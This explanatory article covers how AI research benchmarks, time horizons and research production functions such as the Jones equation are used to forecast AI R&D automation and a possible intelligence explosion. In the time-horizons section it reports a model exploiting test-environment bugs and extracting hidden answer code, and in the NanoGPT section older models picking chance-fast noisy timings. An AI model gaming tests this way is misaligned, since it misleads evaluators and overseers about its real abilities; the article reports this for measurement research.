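# Reading AI research benchmarks through research production functions

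## Research benchmarks and research production functions

AI research benchmarks are fixed sets of machine-learning research or engineering tasks with a scoring rule. Developers and outside evaluators use them to test how well AI systems can do the work of building AI, often alongside human experts who attempt the same tasks. A research production function is an equation that gives the rate of research progress from inputs such as labour and computing power, and from the stock of ideas from earlier research. Economists devised these functions to study economic growth. Forecasters of AI have borrowed them to estimate how much faster AI research would go if AI systems did a larger share of it. The *Technical primer* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this shift AI R&D automation.

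Forecasters need such an equation because a benchmark gives a success rate, or a measure of how good a solution was, on a list of tasks, while they want to know how fast AI as a whole is improving. Company policy and safety planning also depend on that speed. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises a threshold in the safety policy of the AI company Anthropic. Overall capability progress must be twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the automation of research must be a plausible cause. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for severe risks, cites research on economic growth models in calling a runaway loop of automated research plausible, and raises the concern that such a loop would leave developers very little calendar time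 to notice and fix problems.

Outsiders can rarely observe the rate of progress directly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to do so from internal evidence in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Benchmark scores are public and frequent, but several steps lie between a score and a rate of progress, and something can be lost at each.

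### The chain from score to progress

The steps run in this order:

benchmark score → time saved on real tasks → labour uplift → research effort → algorithmic progress → capability progress

Nobody has an accepted formula for the first arrow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that recent models generally beat humans who get between 8 and 40 hours on an optimisation problem, yet have low pass rates on complex debugging. They also note that benchmark questions differ from the problems that come up in training a real language model. Timing people is a more direct approach. In the pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training an existing model). The researchers randomly assigned each participant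 one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed roughly 4.4 hours to reach the performance that participants with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. However, this result compares one AI model with another and covers a single task with a clear numerical target.

Labour uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies researchers' effective labour across all their tasks. It depends on which tasks AI speeds up and how much of the working week those tasks fill, so a large time saving on one task can produce a modest uplift.

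The next step combines this labour with experimental compute, the computing power that researchers use to test ideas. Experimental compute excludes the final training run of a product and the power needed to run AI workers. Research effort, written R, is a single number for the combination of human labour, AI labour and experimental compute. Effort produces algorithmic progress, which, together with larger training runs, produces more capable models. Those models do better on benchmarks and save researchers more time, so the process forms a loop. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides this loop into three stages: capability to research labour, labour to total effort, and effort back to capability.

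### Measuring algorithms and capability

Algorithmic efficiency, written A, is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches last year's level with half the compute, A has doubled. In one series from Cunningham and colleagues, the training time needed to match the text-prediction accuracy of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. By that measure, A grew 700-fold, multiplying by about 2.5 each year.

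Effective compute is training compute multiplied by A. This definition makes better algorithms and more chips interchangeable, so a developer gains as much from doubling A as from doubling the computation in its training run. That simplification is probably not quite right. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many past algorithmic gains helped mainly at large scale. If so, better algorithms would help a developer less if its training runs had stopped growing.

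A common measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks into a single scale. Models' ECI scores have risen almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues use a slope that implies a gain of about 4.5 points for each doubling of effective compute. For comparison, they put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 one point above Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025.

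Because the line is straight and the logarithm of a product is a sum, yearly growth in ECI splits into a part from larger training runs and a part from better algorithms. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Published estimates of yearly growth in A range from about threefold, for the initial stage of training alone, to tenfold for the whole process. These figures imply that algorithms account for roughly 40 to 60 percent of capability growth. Speeding up algorithmic research affects only that part.

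### The Jones equation

The economist Charles Jones published the standard equation for the production of ideas in 1995, to describe how research raises the productivity of an economy. Researchers have since applied it to particular technologies, among them computer hardware, medicine and software. For AI it reads:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

The left-hand side is the speed at which algorithmic efficiency rises. On the right, δ is a constant that sets the units. Most of the disagreement among forecasters is about the two exponents. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, δ · R^λ / A^β, which makes both exponents easier to interpret.

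The exponent λ determines how much the rate of progress rises when more research is done at the same time. If λ were 1, doubling research effort would double the rate of progress. λ is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work and some work has to wait for the results of other work. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho call this the "stepping on toes" effect in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). If λ is 0.75, doubling research effort multiplies the rate of progress by 2^0.75, or about 1.68.

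The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, constant effort produces constant percentage growth forever, as some earlier growth models assumed. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the percentage growth that the same effort produces. "Harder" here refers to proportional gains. A 10 percent improvement to an already efficient algorithm may take far more work than the first 10 percent improvement did, while saving less computation in absolute terms.

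In the Jones equation, λ is the elasticity of dA/dt with respect to research effort, and 1−β is its elasticity with respect to A. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed.

The ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/β, is called the returns to research. For A to grow at a constant percentage rate, R^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so the growth rate of A must equal λ/β times the growth rate of R. If r is 1, a developer must double its research effort for each doubling of algorithmic efficiency to sustain that growth. If r is 0.5, it must quadruple its effort. When effort grows at a steady rate, cumulative effort grows at the same rate, so r is also the percentage gain in A for each 1% increase in cumulative effort.

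The equation is borrowed, and how well it fits any given field is an open question. Erdil and colleagues point out that analysts often do not know which input belongs in R. For a chess program, it might be the people who work on leading chess engines or everyone who writes game-playing software, and in a young field the first group can grow much faster than the second. An analyst who counts only people will also miss growth in experimental compute. They write that often no measure of inputs significantly improves on a version of the equation in which effort has no effect (λ = 0). This result reflects thin data more than the nature of research, but it should lower confidence in any precise value of r.

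### Combining labour and compute

The Jones equation takes R as given. For AI, R has to come from labour and experimental compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, explains that neither is much use alone, because researchers need chips to test their ideas, and chips sit idle or run pointless jobs when nobody supplies ideas. A separate question is how far more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, which economists describe with the elasticity of substitution, σ. The inputs are complements if σ is below 1, so scarcity of one holds back the other, and substitutes if σ is above 1.

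A production function in which σ stays the same at every mix of inputs is a CES function, for constant elasticity of substitution. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this form for AI research. With L for labour, E for experimental compute and γ for the weight on compute:

R = [γ · E^ρ + (1−γ) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

When σ equals 1 this formula breaks down, and its limit is the simpler Cobb-Douglas function, in which a is the labour exponent:

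R = L^a · E^(1−a)

σ makes little difference when labour changes slightly, but a very large difference when labour changes a lot. The table shows the factor by which research effort increases when labour grows and experimental compute stays fixed, with equal weights on the two inputs. The σ values are illustrative.

| Elasticity of substitution | Labour × 4 | Labour × 100 | Ceiling as labour grows without limit |
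|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 (complements) | 1.6 | 1.98 | 2 |
| σ = 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 2 | 10 | none |
| σ = 2 (substitutes) | 2.25 | 30.25 | none |

The three rows are close enough at an uplift of 4 that measurement error could hide the difference, but they differ greatly at 100. An AI company could therefore see a sizeable speed-up from AI labour today and still learn rather little about what would happen if it automated all of its research.

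Most quick calculations use Cobb-Douglas because one number, the labour exponent, describes the effect of labour at any scale. That exponent is the elasticity of effort with respect to labour. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company chooses its inputs to minimise cost, the exponent equals labour's share of research spending, so researchers can estimate it from budgets. Tadepalli uses a version from the AI forecaster Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45.

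### A worked example

Suppose AI makes a company's researchers four times as productive while its experimental compute and training runs stay on their previous path. Suppose also that the labour exponent is 0.5, λ is 0.75, and better algorithms supply half of capability growth. All four numbers are invented. Anthropic staff did report an uplift of about 4 in a 2026 survey, but Cunningham and colleagues consider that figure very likely too high.

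| Step | Calculation | Multiple of the old level | What reduced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour uplift | given | 4.00 | |
| Research effort | 4^0.5 | 2.00 | experimental compute did not rise with labour |
| Rate of algorithmic progress | 2^0.75 | 1.68 | duplicated effort |
| Rate of capability progress | 0.5 × 1.68 + 0.5 × 1 | 1.34 | training compute, the other half of growth, did not speed up |

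In this example, a fourfold increase in labour raises the pace of capability progress by 34 percent, so a year's progress takes about nine months. The largest loss is in the second row, where 300 percent more labour yields 100 percent more effort. The third row gives the research speed-up, the factor by which the rate of algorithmic progress rises, which is 1.68. This is the figure to compare with labour uplift when someone claims that AI has made research "four times faster".

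The result depends on the assumptions, though less than one might expect. Greenblatt's exponents apply directly to software progress, with no further discount for duplicated effort. With them, the same uplift gives a research speed-up of 2.14 and a total speed-up of 1.57. Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that if AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have sped up the research work by much more than a factor of two. Linch adds that physicists at Los Alamos who thought twice as fast would not have built the atomic bomb in half the time.

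The calculation begins at labour uplift because the two earlier links have no equations. Cunningham and colleagues report that there is almost no evidence on how much research effort rises with each point of capability, because uplift studies do not express capability gains in a form that fits the model.

### Faster progress and self-sustaining acceleration

The 1.34 is the pace at the moment the uplift arrives. Nothing in the calculation makes it grow afterwards, and the Jones equation implies that most of the gain wears off, because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner and β then slows progress more. Suppose research effort was already tripling every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume in their calibration, and goes back to tripling after its one-time doubling. The research speed-up then falls from 1.68 to about 1.22 after one year and 1.08 after two. The company's algorithms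 remain 2^r times as efficient as they would otherwise have been, but its rate of progress returns to the old one.

The speed-up lasts only if labour uplift keeps rising, and the obvious source of further uplift is the better AI that the research produces. Self-sustaining acceleration is progress that keeps getting faster through this loop alone, with human labour and physical compute held fixed. Cunningham and colleagues state the test as a total elasticity, which is the percentage by which dA/dt rises when A rises by one percent, counting both the direct effect of A and the indirect effect through more capable AI researchers. If the total is below 1, the growth rate falls toward zero as A increases. If it is exactly 1, growth is steady and exponential. If it is above 1, each proportional improvement comes sooner than the last. The direct effect contributes only 1−β, which is less than 1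 whenever ideas are getting harder to find, so self-sustaining acceleration requires an indirect effect greater than β. In the simplest case, with research fully automated and compute no obstacle, this condition is met when r exceeds 1.

A total above 1 today may not stay above 1. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves one component of training while another doesn't improve. For example, if the code that runs on the chips operates at 50 percent of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency. After that, the component that AI cannot improve determines the pace of progress.

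Writers use the term "recursive self-improvement" for more than one of these cases. AISI reserves it for research that needs no human intervention, while others apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research. Full automation and self-sustaining acceleration are separate claims, and either could be true for some time without the other. Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster even if no further acceleration follows, and thinks that speedup alone would be more than society could handle.

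Forecasters who accept this arithmetic reach three different conclusions. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that AI systems able to automate AI research could set off a runaway feedback loop and extremely fast progress. Others expect experimental compute and the tasks that AI cannot yet do to keep the speed-up modest, however much AI labour becomes available. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the key elasticities are too poorly known to settle the question, and that AI companies should measure and publish the data needed to estimate them precisely.

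## What machine-learning engineering benchmarks measure

How much we can infer about real research from a benchmark score depends on the test's design. In a typical task, an AI agent (a language model that can run commands and read the results) receives instructions, some starting code, a machine with graphics processors (GPUs) and a limit on time or spending. When the agent stops, a program scores the result. Some tasks are pass or fail. Others have a continuous score, such as how fast the code runs, so an agent or a human can often do a little better by working longer.

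### RE-Bench

*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) contains seven tasks of the continuous kind. One is to make a GPU program run faster, and another is to use small experiments to predict the best settings for a larger training run. Sixty-one human experts made 71 attempts at the tasks, each lasting eight hours.

The seven tasks use different units, so the designers put every result on one scale:

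score = (result − starting result) / (reference result − starting result)

The starting result comes from the code that every participant receives, and the reference result comes from a strong solution the designers prepared in advance. If the starting code gets 10 percent of cases right and the reference solution gets 50 percent, a participant who reaches 30 percent scores 0.5. A participant who beats the reference solution scores above 1. The experts scored above zero in 82 percent of attempts and matched or beat the reference solution in 24 percent.

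Scores on this scale don't directly measure an amount of research. Going from 0.8 to 0.9 may take far longer than going from 0 to 0.1, and the difference will vary between tasks. Wijk and colleagues therefore compared humans and agents at several time budgets, counting the best of several separate attempts. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with a total of 32 hours across separate attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the agents.

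Those agents ran on models from 2024, so their scores are out of date. The crossing still matters because it shows that whether agents are better than humans at such a task depends on the budget. In a note on measuring agents by cost, METR (2026) finds the same pattern in PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark in which agents try to replicate published machine-learning papers. MLE-bench uses past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build predictive models, so human results already exist for comparison.

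*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can carry out a whole experiment. Its 461 tasks are drawn from 51 AI papers. Each task supplies a research question and incomplete code, and the agent has to form a hypothesis, design and run an experiment, and analyse the results. Agents scored 20 to 35 percent on single aspects such as design, but completed a full working experiment only 0.5 percent of the time. This is roughly the gap we would expect if success on each part were independent. An agent that got each of four parts right 30 percent of the time would then get all four right 0.8 percent of the time. By the same arithmetic, a moderate gain on each part can produce a sudden jump in complete experiments. The agents tested are older than today's leading models, so the scores are out of date.

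### Time horizons

Scores on different benchmarks do not share a unit. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed human working time as a common one. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, that it completes with a probability of one half. METR, where Kwa and colleagues developed the method, first pays experts to do each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on every task and fits a curve, which one can write as:

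probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

Here t is how long a task takes a human, H is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, the model's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon.

The hours measure how difficult a task is for a person. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the person is closer to a new hire than to an experienced employee, because the experts have never seen the code before. The horizon is also not a sharp cutoff. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

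In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated that the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's latest update is from November 20, 2026. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about one working week, and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months.

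In the full title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is a shortage of long tasks. In May METR warned that its suite gave unreliable results above 16 hours, and the November update added much longer tasks. Another reason is that models cheat. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the test environment more often than any public model METR had run on the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours (with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400) when it excluded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three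 figures robust.

The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to account for this. Counting the humans who tried and failed raises horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the spread between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The trend is therefore much more reliable than any single horizon. However, this check could not rule out that METR had used stronger experts on harder tasks, which might change the trend.

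Even if AI time horizons double at a steady rate, the difficulty of the tasks models can complete may not rise steadily. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops the assumption that difficulty for AI rises evenly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, it finds that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Moving from a three-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier for models than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The original assumption holds fairly well above 30 minutes, where all the leading models now are.

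### Company test suites

AI companies publish a system card, a report on abilities and risks, with each major model. The cards for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 compare model scores with thresholds, each of which is the average score a human would reach in a given time. METR notes that human baselines, where they exist, are usually for eight or 40 hours. A model that passes the 40-hour threshold gets the same mark whether its solution would have taken a human 41 hours or 400.

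Recent models generally beat such baselines on optimisation problems but have low pass rates on complex debugging. A plausible reason is that an agent optimising code gets a score after every attempt and can keep whatever raises it, whereas debugging a failed training run may give no sign of progress until the cause is found.

Anthropic also tests how well a model could substitute for its own researchers, and scores are still well below the maximum. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator thezvi, gives the scores from the company's August 2026 report: 54.8 percent for Mythos Preview, 50.3 percent for its successor Mythos 5, and 62.8 percent for an unreleased model used only internally. On AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the unreleased model was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. thezvi guesses that Anthropic left out general skills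 the model did not need. If so, a company can improve a model's research ability faster than a general index would show.

Tests of judgement show a clearer gap. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. These results come closest to testing whether a model can choose a good next step in research, but they rely on human graders, whose opinions are slower to collect and harder to compare than running times.

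### The NanoGPT speedrun

Researchers have used a public competition, the NanoGPT speedrun, to compare agents with humans who have worked for much longer than 40 hours. Contributors try to train a small language model (124 million parameters) to a fixed level of accuracy on eight GPUs in as little time as possible. Each new record builds on the previous record's code.

*Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* (METR, 2026) classifies all 77 speedrun records up to March 2026, by which time 36 contributors had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speed-up. Ideas that METR rated shallow or moderate, such as switching to a newly released software library, account for most of this, a factor of about 21. Deeper ideas appeared throughout. The best known is Muon, a new method for updating a model's weights during training, which other developers later used in much larger models.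 Muon was the only one of the first 20 records whose core idea originated in the speedrun, compared with a third of later records, set after contributors had caught up with published research.

The official history credits four of the records jointly to an AI agent and a human. All four are real but shallow improvements. One agent found that the software had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug that humans had missed for months. METR is cautious about comparing these records with human ones, because most recent human records are shallow too and four cases are too few to show a difference. The history also omits failed attempts, the agents' computing costs and how much the humans directed them.

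### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer an explanation for the crossing in RE-Bench. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. A robot picks quickly but reaches only the lower branches, while a human is slower and can reach them all. The share of apples left on the tree is:

h · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − h) · e^(−r_H·x_H)

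Here h is the share of improvements the agent can find, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on humans and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds improvements. Spending on either reduces the first term, but only spending on humans reduces the second.

Suppose 30 percent of improvements are within the agent's reach. For each $1,000, the agent finds about 10 percent of those that remain there, while a human finds about 1 percent of everything that remains. With these invented numbers, each working alone would find:

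| Spending | Agent | Human |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 19% | 10% |
| $20,000 | 26% | 18% |
| $34,000 | 29% | 29% |
| $68,000 | 30% | 49% |

At $34,000 the agent has done as much as the human. Another $34,000 buys one more percentage point from the agent and 20 from the human, so one agent can equal one human while two agents fall far short of two humans. A company that wants the most from its budget should stop paying for the agent well before the curves cross, when the next dollar would buy more from a human. That happens at

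x_A = (1/r_A) · ln[ h(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − h) · r_H) ]

which is about $13,500 here.

The apple-picking model contradicts an assumption of the Jones equation, which matters when inferring progress from benchmark scores. The Jones equation describes the state of a technology with one number, A, so it makes no difference who found the earlier ideas. In the apple-picking model it makes a great difference, because an agent does well on code that only humans have optimised and badly on code that a similar agent has already optimised. A new AI model therefore produces a jump, after which progress returns to the human rate until a better AI model arrives. Frequent releases could make these jumps look like smooth growth. Growth could even become self-reinforcing if each doubling of the agents' time horizon led to more than one doubling in the next generation.

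Cunningham and Shetty support the model with cases from several fields. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left an agent for about two days to improve a small training program. It tried roughly 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the training time by around 11 percent. Karpathy described these changes as real but not novel. On the benchmark AlgoTune, one of the largest gains, a factor of 142, came from replacing ordinary Python code with calls to a standard library. But the model leaves out agents that work alongside people, the scarcity of compute for experiments, and the new, easy improvements that may become possible when a human has a deep idea, which would keep agents useful for longer than the equation implies.

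### The expenditure horizon

METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent would achieve more than a human for the same money. The budget includes the costs of experiments and of running the agent, which time horizons leave unspecified.

METR tried the idea on NanoGPT in July 2026. Two leading contributors estimated the hours they spent on six records, and an AI model estimated the human effort behind the rest. By these estimates, each 1 percent gain in speed took about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. That figure hardly changed as the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, which would put β near zero over that range. METR doubts that β would stay near zero over a longer range.

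METR tested agents by starting six models from record 78 and letting each spend up to $10,000 over five days. The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR reran their code, because the models had picked results from many noisy timings that were fast only by chance. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a real gain of about 1.5 percent and a horizon of $3,300, equal to about 22 hours of human work. GPT-5.5 came next, with a gain of about 1 percent and a horizon of $2,300. METR estimates that all human work on the speedrun cost about $250,000.

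The competition's maintainer would have accepted around 70 percent of these two models' ideas, but called the ideas "mostly fiddling with knobs". The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human effort. If 1 percent cost humans $1,000, the horizon of Opus 4.8 would be $120, and if it cost $10,000, the horizon would be $14,400.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the study already lacks several stronger models, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5. Results from a related contest suggest that these models can find improvements that are harder to find. Contestants try to reduce the number of training steps and are allowed to change little except the optimiser, the procedure that updates the model's weights. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks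 and lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. In a later comparison by Prime Intellect, the human record was 2,600 steps. Fable 5 went from 3,290 steps to 2,726, closing 82 percent of the gap to the human record, and Opus 4.8 closed 39 percent. Some of this progress could come from memory, since METR found signs that models knew later solutions when it started them from an old NanoGPT record.

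Newer agents also make better use of long runs. *Infrathon* (2026), a benchmark of optimising the software that AI systems run on, compares one long run with the best of two or four shorter runs using the same total GPU time. In tests of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on six tasks, the long run did better in nine of 12 comparisons, including all four on whole systems. Short runs were still competitive on operators, the individual computations that make up a model. The plateau in the apple-picking model may therefore come later for current agents working on large, connected software. The comparison includes no humans, so it cannot show where the human and agent curves now cross.

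### What the tests leave out

METR says a good test problem should have properties such as a well-defined measure of success, regular progress and checking that takes few resources. It adds that each property narrows the test's scope and may make agents look more useful than they are, because much of AI research has none of these properties. The tests can also understate agents' usefulness, because they measure agents working alone, and a human working with an agent may do better than either alone.

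In nearly all these tests, somebody else has chosen the problem. A research team must decide which problem to use its next month of computing time on, and A rises little if the team quickly solves an unimportant one. Cunningham and colleagues also consider the possibility that AI gets much better at particular kinds of optimisation but not at other kinds of algorithmic improvement, in which case scores could rise steeply while research as a whole progresses more slowly.

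Vague goals are also hard to benchmark, because an automatic scorer needs a criterion fixed in advance, and work that meets it may still be unusable. METR's *Notes* summarise a March 2026 finding that maintainers would have rejected about half of the recent AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for repairing real software.

Feedback on the speedrun takes less than two minutes. METR notes that a developer may need to spend millions of dollars on computing before the effect of a change to a leading model's training is clear. An agent that succeeds by trying 700 variations cannot do that when each trial is so expensive. Developers test ideas on small models first, but small models are an imperfect guide because many past gains helped mainly at large scale. A trick that saves a second on a 124-million-parameter model may save nothing on one a thousand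 times larger. Muon did carry over to models of that size, but developers could confirm this only by training them.

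## The view that automating AI research will produce lasting acceleration

Some forecasters see rising scores on research benchmarks as early signs that AI systems can do the work of AI researchers. They expect these systems to replace researchers and then improve fast enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of the research. Eth and Davidson call this self-sustaining acceleration a software intelligence explosion. By software they mean everything except hardware: algorithms, training data, fine-tuning and the tools built around a model.

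The view has prominent supporters. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has 22 authors, including the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper calls the evidence preliminary and mixed, but says it suggests that an intelligence explosion is possible.

### From benchmark scores to an automated workforce

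Chan and colleagues point out that in 2023 AI systems could complete only research tasks that take experts seconds, and that the best systems now complete tasks that take experts hours or days. They tentatively extrapolate that if the length of the tasks AI can complete keeps doubling about every three months, by mid-2028 AI will be able to complete tasks that take several months, as long as many AI research projects. They also note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete.

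Benchmarks contain well-defined problems, and research often does not. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) answers this objection in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* by comparing AI research to mathematics. He observes that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask deep questions or open new fields. That inability matters in mathematics, where the aim is human understanding. AI companies mostly want to know which training recipe works better, so a persistent search through well-defined options is more useful to them than to mathematicians.

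One critic, Cindy Wu, replied that most of the work lies in turning a vague goal into a metric that AI can't game. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers that developers already have such metrics, for example how well a model predicts text held out of its training data. Patel adds that good learning methods tend to be general. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, and it later proved good at generating images too. This answer is fair for the initial stage of training but weaker for work such as designing new evaluations, where METR's staff found none of the models' proposals useful.

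If AI systems reach expert level, the supply of chips determines how many can work at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10^13 tokens (word fragments) a day. Agents in RE-Bench produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, and Chan and colleagues count that as one researcher's working day. The chips could therefore run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty of about a factor of ten either way, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ.

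This estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than current systems. Eth and Davidson consider a much worse case, in which an AI needs thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million AI systems would then do the work of only a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson expect falling running costs to remove this disadvantage soon afterwards.

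### Deriving the condition

The argument for further acceleration starts from the Jones equation:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

Before automation, research effort R rises mainly because companies hire people and buy chips. After full automation, AI systems supply all the labour. If a better algorithm halves the computation needed to run one of them, the same chips can run twice as many. Assume for now that experimental compute never runs short. R is then proportional to A, so R = kA for some constant k. Substituting this gives

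dA/dt = δ · k^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by A gives the proportional growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ · k^λ · A^(λ−β)

A is the only quantity on the right that changes, so the growth rate rises with A if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is smaller. Since r = λ/β, progress speeds up when r is above 1, stays at a constant exponential rate when r equals 1, and slows down when r is below 1. Each doubling of A doubles the workforce, which multiplies the pace by 2^λ, but it also makes the next proportional gain 2^β times as hard. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

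In the step R = kA, A measures how efficiently a company can *train* a model. More efficient training gives the company a more capable AI, not more copies of the old one. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to these capability gains, and they admit that this is questionable. The equation could overstate or understate the effect of better models. They point out that a huge number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius, in which case the equation understates it.

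### Two cases in numbers

Eth and Davidson illustrate both outcomes with AI workers who each write one paper a month. They start with one worker, and the first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can run two workers. Each later doubling needs three times as many papers as the one before in the slowing case, and 1.5 times as many in the accelerating case. The table extends their example to a fourth doubling.

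| Doubling | Workers | Slowing case: papers | Slowing case: months | Accelerating case: papers | Accelerating case: months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 8 | 54 | 6.75 | 6.75 | 0.8 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. Progress slows if the work needed for each doubling grows faster than the workforce, which doubles each time, and accelerates if it grows more slowly. The slowing case corresponds to an r of about 0.63 and the accelerating case to about 1.7.

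In the accelerating case, the intervals never add up to more than eight months, however many doublings there are, so the arithmetic implies infinite progress by then. Nobody expects that, because r has to fall as software approaches physical limits. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) also shows that progress can't become infinite in finite time unless the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. If that time is fixed, growth can still be faster than exponential, but progress remains finite at any given time.

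Training runs for leading models can take three months or more, so the loop is currently slow. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For instance, they could use a 30-fold gain to cut training time by a factor of three and use the remaining factor of ten to train a better model. Eth and Davidson conclude that retraining would probably delay an explosion without preventing it.

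They also argue that progress could be dramatic even if it slows. If the first doubling after automation takes a month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, but five still fit into 300 days, for a roughly 30-fold improvement. They compare this, very roughly, to the current yearly improvement from software and hardware combined, and it would come from AI that could already do all of the research.

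### Davidson and Houlden's forecast

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assign probabilities to the argument. They imagine AI replacing each researcher with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. They hold compute constant and combine it with labour in a Cobb-Douglas function with labour exponent *a*. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(aλ−β), so progress speeds up only if aλ/β is above 1. They call this ratio r, so their r includes a discount for scarce experimental compute, unlike the r of Chan and colleagues.

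For the initial research speed-up, they collected estimates from several methods:

| Method | Research speed-up |
|---|---|
| Five AI researchers, asked for one overall figure | 10 |
| The same five, asked about each source of speed-up separately | 28 |
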